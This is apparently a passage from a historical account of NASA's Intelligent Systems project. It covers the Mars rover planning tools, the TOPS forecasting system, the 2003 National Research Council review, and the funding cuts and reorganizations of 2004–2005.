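How much time CIP saved is unknown. The Ames magazine gave no count of users or hours saved. Its one striking figure, up to 50 percent more science on the most difficult days, was a scientist's estimate for MAPGEN rather than CIP. A fair measurement would have been hard to make because one team ran both rovers, and NASA would not have withheld schedules from half the team for an experiment.

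MERBoard, another Ames tool for the mission, is a clearer example of human-centered computing. It was a set of large touch-screen displays, connected through a central server, that groups of scientists and engineers could use together. Gossweiler described how the developers watched people use the displays and kept adjusting them for a team of more than 200. According to NASA Ames, MERBoard was still in use during the extended mission, as was Viz, a program that turned rover images into a three-dimensional view of the ground. The K9 team also used Viz.

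The rover tools were less integrated than Coughlan's phrase "data and planning system" suggests. Teams had built them separately, which NASA Ames itself called a serious limitation, and anyone who wanted to combine them had to export data from one and translate it for another. Ames and JPL therefore began work on a successor, Ensemble, in which every tool would use the same representation of the data. A scientist could then choose a target in an image and see it in the plan without converting anything. NASA intended to use Ensemble for its 2007 Phoenix lander and for planning activities on the Mars Science Laboratory. The rover tools had thus proved useful enough for NASA to want a more integrated version.

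### From satellite data to forecasts

The third milestone is almost certainly the Terrestrial Observation and Prediction System (TOPS). Its name resembles Coughlan's phrase "terrestrial satellite observation system", and he co-authored papers about TOPS. The trade magazine EOM reported in 2003 that NASA's Earth science organization and CICT had funded TOPS and researchers at the University of Montana, Utah State University and California State University Monterey Bay had developed it. The evidence for the project's own share is therefore Coughlan's account. He claimed only "key components", which is consistent with contributions from the other sponsors and the universities.

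Scientists had long used satellite data to calculate how land and plants exchange water and carbon, but mostly after the fact. A study of last year's drought is of little help to someone deciding whether to irrigate this week. Nemani, Votava and colleagues argued in *Terrestrial observation and prediction system* that helping people manage natural resources required real-time analysis. This meant automating work that researchers had done slowly by hand, so that it could be repeated quickly.

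TOPS collects satellite images, measurements from weather stations, and forecasts of weather or climate. These differ in format, in the size of the area they cover and in how often they arrive, so the software converts them into matching maps and feeds those into models of how plants, soil and water behave. According to NASA's *Terrestrial Observation and Prediction System (TOPS) Biogeochemical cycle (BGC) model*, the models' estimates include leaf area, soil moisture, snow, photosynthesis, and the water that soil and plants give off to the air. The models can use current weather to estimate today's conditions, which is called a "nowcast", or a weather forecast to predict future ones.

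As a simplified example, suppose the soil in a field holds 60 millimeters of water that plants can reach. The model needs both satellite images, which show a thick cover of leaves, and weather data to estimate that the crop will use 6 millimeters a day. If no rain is due, only 18 millimeters will be left after a week, and the farmer should plan to irrigate.

The example also shows how easily a forecast can go wrong. If the crop actually uses 8 millimeters a day, because the week is hotter than predicted or the model is slightly off, only 4 millimeters will be left. An error of a third in the daily rate is enough to make the shortage an emergency. A forecaster can find such errors by comparing predictions with measurements from soil probes, snow surveys or stream flow, and should also check whether the system does better than assuming the average for the time of year.

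Coughlan's abstract contains no comparison of this kind. *Ecological Forecasting*, another abstract for the same meeting, described TOPS as "an operational system" with rapid access to large and varied data sets. That description is evidence of automation, which the milestone required, but not of accuracy. It also came from the system's own developers.

Later use is somewhat better evidence that the output was worth having. Nemani, Hashimoto and colleagues (2009), in *Monitoring and forecasting ecosystem dynamics using the Terrestrial Observation and Prediction System*, applied the system to snow cover, plant growth and the timing of the seasons in protected areas. NASA's *Terrestrial Observation and Prediction System (TOPS)* lists work on the national parks among the system's uses, including forecasts of how climate change would affect Yosemite. In another project, NASA combined satellite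 data with local weather observations to tell California growers how much water their crops needed. Cooke had wanted the research to serve practical decisions like the growers'.

NASA reported that TOPS supplied 1.5 terabytes of processed data to government agencies, universities and companies over one three-year period. NASA's satellites collected more than that in a single day, but a small, finished map is more useful to a park manager than a mass of raw images. The maps were still awkward to get, because users had to download them from a standard file server and could not first search the data or select the part they needed.

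## How was the work judged, and what became of the project?

While the project was building its demonstrations, NASA asked the National Research Council, which organizes expert advice for the US government, to judge the technical quality of CICT and the two other programs in its theme. The reviewers worked from June 2002 to May 2003. They thought well of most of the research but had a lower opinion of how NASA managed it. They warned that constant reorganization was doing harm, but NASA reorganized the work again within a year of their last meeting.

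### The 2003 review

The National Research Council set up a panel for each of the three programs, and a committee drawn mainly from the panels to combine their findings. The CICT panel heard an overview at Ames in June 2002. In July it reviewed Intelligent Systems and Strategic Research at JPL, according to the list of meetings in the Council's *An Assessment of NASA's Pioneering Revolutionary Technology Program*. The Council gave NASA its first conclusions in January 2003, in the *Interim Report of NRC Review of NASA's Pioneering Revolutionary Technology Program*. CICT's managers replied on April 21, about two weeks before the committee's final meeting. The reviewers could therefore note what NASA had changed, but they could seldom tell whether the changes had worked.

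In its executive summary, the National Research Council set four criteria for calling a task "world-class":

1. The researchers had produced results, such as publications, patents, or software that a mission or a company had accepted.
2. The task had strong links to actual flight projects, flight engineers or scientists who would use the results.
3. The researchers had connections with the research community outside NASA.
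4. Outside experts recognized them as authorities on the subject.

The panel rated 17 of CICT's 242 tasks, or 7 percent, as world-class. The share was 10 percent across all three programs and about 20 percent in the one for new spacecraft concepts and instruments. The criteria explain part of the gap between CICT and that program. People who build instruments usually have a customer from the start, while a theorist working on quantum algorithms could lead the field and still fail the second test. The 7 percent therefore reflects how much of the work was both excellent and already useful, more than how much was excellent science. The panel also judged the great majority of CICT's research good enough to continue, and named only nine tasks that NASA should hand over to users, close as complete or drop.

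It rated four areas world-class: autonomous robots, planning and scheduling, software verification and validation, and space communications hardware. Planning and scheduling was central to the automated reasoning element of Intelligent Systems. The robots probably also belonged at least partly to the project, since it shared the cost of the K9 rover. NASA's fiscal 2004 budget placed software verification in another CICT project, and space communications had its own project.

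The reviewers found little high-risk research in any of the three programs. One exception they gave was the neural-network flight control for damaged aircraft that Intelligent Systems had helped to fund, which the committee thought so unusual that regulators might have trouble approving it. But the committee did not want NASA to pursue novelty for its own sake, and pointed out that research in a fashionable field such as quantum computing could still be mediocre or of little use to NASA.

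### What the reviewers wanted changed

The panel repeatedly met researchers who poorly understood what the final application of their work would require. It recommended that every task have a clear, realistic and challenging measure of technical success. CICT's Space Communications project already set such goals, even for its most basic research. Intelligent Systems was less consistent. K9 had a numerical target and a baseline, but Coughlan's account of the satellite observation system gave no standard for accuracy.

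CICT responded by appointing a coordinator for systems analysis, which estimates how much a new technology would improve a whole mission. The committee said it was too early to judge the result. The appointment was only a partial answer, because one person could hardly set a sensible goal for each of 242 tasks.

Outside review was another weakness. NASA used it fairly well to choose among proposals from universities and companies. For in-house research, NASA used it "only sparingly, if at all", according to the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment of the Pioneering Revolutionary Technology Program*. The council's committee wanted all research to face competition, with separate contests for NASA staff and outsiders to avoid conflicts of interest. It suggested, for example, that NASA open a fifth of the money to new proposals each year and use the rest to continue existing grants.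 The equivalent of the whole budget would then be up for competition every five years, without putting everyone's funding at risk at once.

CICT's managers agreed to have outside experts review more of the in-house work. The committee called this a positive step but had not checked how well the new procedure worked. It also wanted researchers to publish more in peer-reviewed journals, and by April 2003 it saw some signs of closer contact with outside researchers. Outsiders already knew NASA's robotics and software verification teams well, but few had heard of its tools for parallel programming.

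The sharpest criticism of a single Intelligent Systems element concerned human-centered computing. Early in the review, the panel found little use of assessments based on cognitive human factors, the study of how people perceive, remember and decide. This was a serious gap because the element was meant to improve models of human attention and memory. The panel reported an improvement after CICT made changes in response to the interim report, but it still asked for better coordination between NASA's centers and new research on collaboration at a distance. Such research would soon be relevant to the Spirit and Opportunity mission, whose scientists would be working from their home institutions.

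The committee also found that promising technology often failed to move from research into missions. A research program would stop funding a technology once it thought it mature enough to use, before any mission was willing to take it on. The committee named JPL's robotics work in CICT as an exception. It recommended that research programs and missions share the cost of the transition, and that NASA make this arrangement a formal milestone. One of CICT's sister programs already shared costs this way, but the committee mentioned no new step by CICT.

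CICT also had the opposite problem. Some tasks kept spending research money to maintain useful tools they had produced for the rest of NASA. The panel wanted this to stop. In both cases, nobody had settled in advance who would take over. JPL's later decision to pay for the rover tools CIP and MAPGEN was the kind of handover the panel had in mind.

The committee's complaint about reorganization went beyond CICT. In ten years, parts of the theme had belonged to five NASA enterprises. The White House budget office planned five years at a time, but NASA had restructured the research every one or two years, and it renamed the whole theme during the twelve-month review. The committee blamed some of these changes on "advocacy hype" and said that stable projects did better technically over the long run, especially in basic research. This was the judgment of experienced reviewers, not a measured comparison.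 They acknowledged that some of the best groups had made progress despite the upheaval.

### The move to Exploration Systems

On January 14, 2004, President George W. Bush announced a plan to return astronauts to the Moon by 2020 and later send them to Mars. NASA created an Exploration Systems Enterprise to develop the vehicles and technology. According to NASA's *President's FY 2005 Budget Request*, the agency moved the relevant parts of its Aerospace Technology Enterprise there and renamed the remainder Aeronautics. CICT was among the parts that moved. In September 2004, the NASA Ames Research Center's *Draft Statement of Work for Computational Sciences Research and Development Services*, written for a support contract, placed CICT under Exploration Systems and still listed Intelligent Systems as part of CICT.

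The new home seemed to suit it. Cooke had argued in 2001 that astronauts on Mars would need software to do much of mission control's work, and NASA now had orders to send astronauts there. NASA also proposed to raise spending on Human and Robotic Technology, the budget heading that now covered CICT, from $679 million in fiscal 2004 to $1,094 million in 2005. But $438 million of the 2005 amount, more than the entire increase, was for Project Prometheus, which was to develop nuclear power and propulsion for spacecraft.

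CICT's share came from a smaller budget heading, Advanced Space Technology. NASA had requested $359.5 million for that heading but reduced the figure to $337.7 million by February 2005, partly by planning to select fewer new projects. NASA's *FY 2005 Operating Plan* (2005) has no separate line for CICT. The program's name appears only in a list of items that Congress had added to the budget, beside $3 million for research on mobile broadband, which is weak evidence that CICT still operated as a program.

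Work on flight control for damaged aircraft was delayed in the same year, for reasons unrelated to the Moon. NASA's aeronautics organization needed $10 million for the X-43A, an experimental aircraft that flew at nearly ten times the speed of sound in November 2004. It took $7 million of this from flight demonstrations, which delayed the intelligent flight control work on the F-15 and C-17. The committee had expected trouble with regulators, but the funding cut delayed the work first.

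As of late 2005, the F-15 test was scheduled for 2006, according to NASA Ames Research Center's *Exploration Research*. The aircraft had both its normal control system and the neural network, so engineers could test the network without endangering the aircraft. Ames had also written software to monitor the network in flight and estimate whether it was still reliable. Such a tool might eventually help persuade regulators.

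NASA reorganized again before its next budget, merging the Exploration Systems Enterprise with the enterprise for biological and physical research to form the Exploration Systems Mission Directorate, according to its summary of the fiscal 2006 request. Research that had belonged to Aerospace Technology at the start of 2004 was thus in its second new organization in little more than a year.

### Did NASA cancel the project?

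The project probably ended as planned rather than being suddenly cancelled, though its exact closing date is uncertain. Its planned successor, Systems Autonomy, was due to start in fiscal 2005, which began in October 2004, the month of K9's test. Coughlan's December 2005 list of completed milestones is also what a manager would write about a project that had finished its planned work.

What became of the planned successor is less clear. By 2005, Ames had a project called Collaborative Decision Systems, which had much the same job as Systems Autonomy: to bring existing components together and test them as complete systems. It had three parts:

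- software that lets robots act on their own and automates tasks such as planning;
- ways for astronauts, ground staff and robots to work as a team;
- tools that find faults and help a crew manage them without waiting for Earth.

The first two continue automated reasoning and human-centered computing, and the third continues the work on diagnosis. Nothing in the new project corresponds to intelligent data understanding or revolutionary computing. NASA seems to have kept the research that a crew on the Moon could use and left researchers in the other areas to find other sponsors. Ames did not describe Collaborative Decision Systems as the successor to Intelligent Systems, so the connection is an inference from this overlap.

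Ames also planned to reuse some of the work directly in a demonstration on Earth in late 2005. Robots would supervise other robots, and software would monitor and advise an astronaut working outside. The plan included placing an instrument on a target in a single command cycle, which had been K9's main achievement.

Researchers outside this project had to compete for money from Exploration Systems. NASA chose some of the work through an open call, a Broad Agency Announcement, and some from proposals within its own centers. This partly provided the competition the Council had asked for, but the researchers who won had little security.

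### The cuts of October 2005

In early 2005, NASA requested $919.2 million for Exploration Systems Research and Technology in fiscal 2006, nearly a third more than the $695.6 million in its 2005 plan, according to NASA's *Appropriation Summary*. But after finishing a study of how it would return to the Moon, NASA decided to have its new crew vehicle flying by 2012 instead of 2014, and to pay for the faster schedule by cutting long-term research.

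*NASA Realigns Research and Technology to Accelerate CEV/CLV* (Forehand, 2005), a NASA headquarters memo dated October 28, listed 80 projects that NASA would end, 51 from the open call and 29 from its own centers. NASA had planned to spend about $265 million on them in fiscal 2006. After subtracting $59 million in other adjustments and $32 million in termination costs, it expected to free $174 million for the new vehicles.

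Judging by their titles, at least a dozen of the canceled projects were in fields that Intelligent Systems had worked in. The amounts are what NASA had planned to spend in fiscal 2006.

| Field | Canceled projects | Planned spending, $ millions |
|---|---|---|
| Robots for inspection, prospecting and assembly | 4 | 18.2 |
| Fault detection and system health | 3 | 15.1 |
| Autonomous software and its verification | 3 | 6.0 |
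| Teamwork between people and machines | 2 | 3.6 |

The canceled projects were not necessarily continuations of Intelligent Systems tasks. Forehand's memo named neither Intelligent Systems nor Collaborative Decision Systems, so it does not show what happened to the latter. But NASA was clearly less willing to pay for long-range research in these fields. One of the canceled projects was on verifying autonomous systems, and the Council had found world-class work in both verification and autonomy two years earlier.

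NASA now wanted research that served the new vehicles directly. Technologies had to reach TRL 6, meaning a prototype had been tested in realistic conditions, in time for the preliminary design of the vehicle that would use them. This addressed one of the Council's complaints, because a technology with a customer and a deadline is less likely to go unused. But NASA did this largely by dropping work that had no early customer, and the Council had also asked for stable funding and more ambitious goals. In the next budget, NASA again cut technology work that did not contribute directly to near-term priorities and gave the money to the crew vehicle.

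### Grants, staff and what survived

According to Forehand's memo, NASA promised to keep about 322 student grants going through fiscal 2006, so that some 1,100 investigators and students had time to find other support. Those grants belonged to Human Systems Research and Technology, which dealt with subjects such as life support and crew health, so these figures don't show how many AI researchers lost funding. The projects from the open call accounted for about two-thirds of the canceled spending on exploration technology, so contractors outside NASA probably bore most of that loss. It is unknown how much of it fell on universities, or whether it affected any grant that Intelligent Systems had awarded.

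The research division itself seems to have survived at Ames. It had about 250 civil servants and contractors in 2004, according to NASA, and about 300 according to a later description. These rough totals could hide departures or a change in the mix of staff.

The change in the center's role is clearer. Ames had managed CICT for the whole agency. Under the October 2005 plan, NASA's Langley Research Center would manage technology development for exploration, and Ames would only support various projects. Ames received other responsibilities in exchange, including management of the robotic lunar program and work on heat shields. Its AI specialists would still develop fault-detection algorithms for the new launch vehicle and help with mission control software. But this work supported vehicles that other centers managed, and Ames no longer ran a large research program in which it could pursue its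 own ideas about AI.

Several lines of research were still active at Ames in 2005, though their funding histories are mixed. A new version of the diagnostic software, Livingstone 2, had run on the Earth Observing One satellite for at least 143 days, including 55 consecutive days. It identified every fault that engineers simulated in the satellite's imaging sequence. Simulated faults are an easier test than real ones, because the engineers who invent them know what the software can represent. Ames had also extended the planner EUROPA to handle continuous quantities that a plan uses up, such as energy.

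On June 27, 2005, the astronaut John Phillips tried a program called Clarissa on the International Space Station, in the first trial of a spoken dialogue system in space. Clarissa read procedures aloud and responded to spoken commands, which left the astronaut's hands and eyes free for the job. It had a vocabulary of about 260 words. Because its microphone was always on, it sometimes treated conversation as commands. Later research with Xerox cut that error rate from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

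The organization at Ames has lasted longest. It was still the Computational Sciences Division in September 2004, but by the second half of 2005 it had become the Intelligent Systems Division, taking the project's name at about the time the project ended. The division now works on software for groups of spacecraft, which is good evidence that the field of research survived at Ames but does not show that any software the project paid for is still in use.
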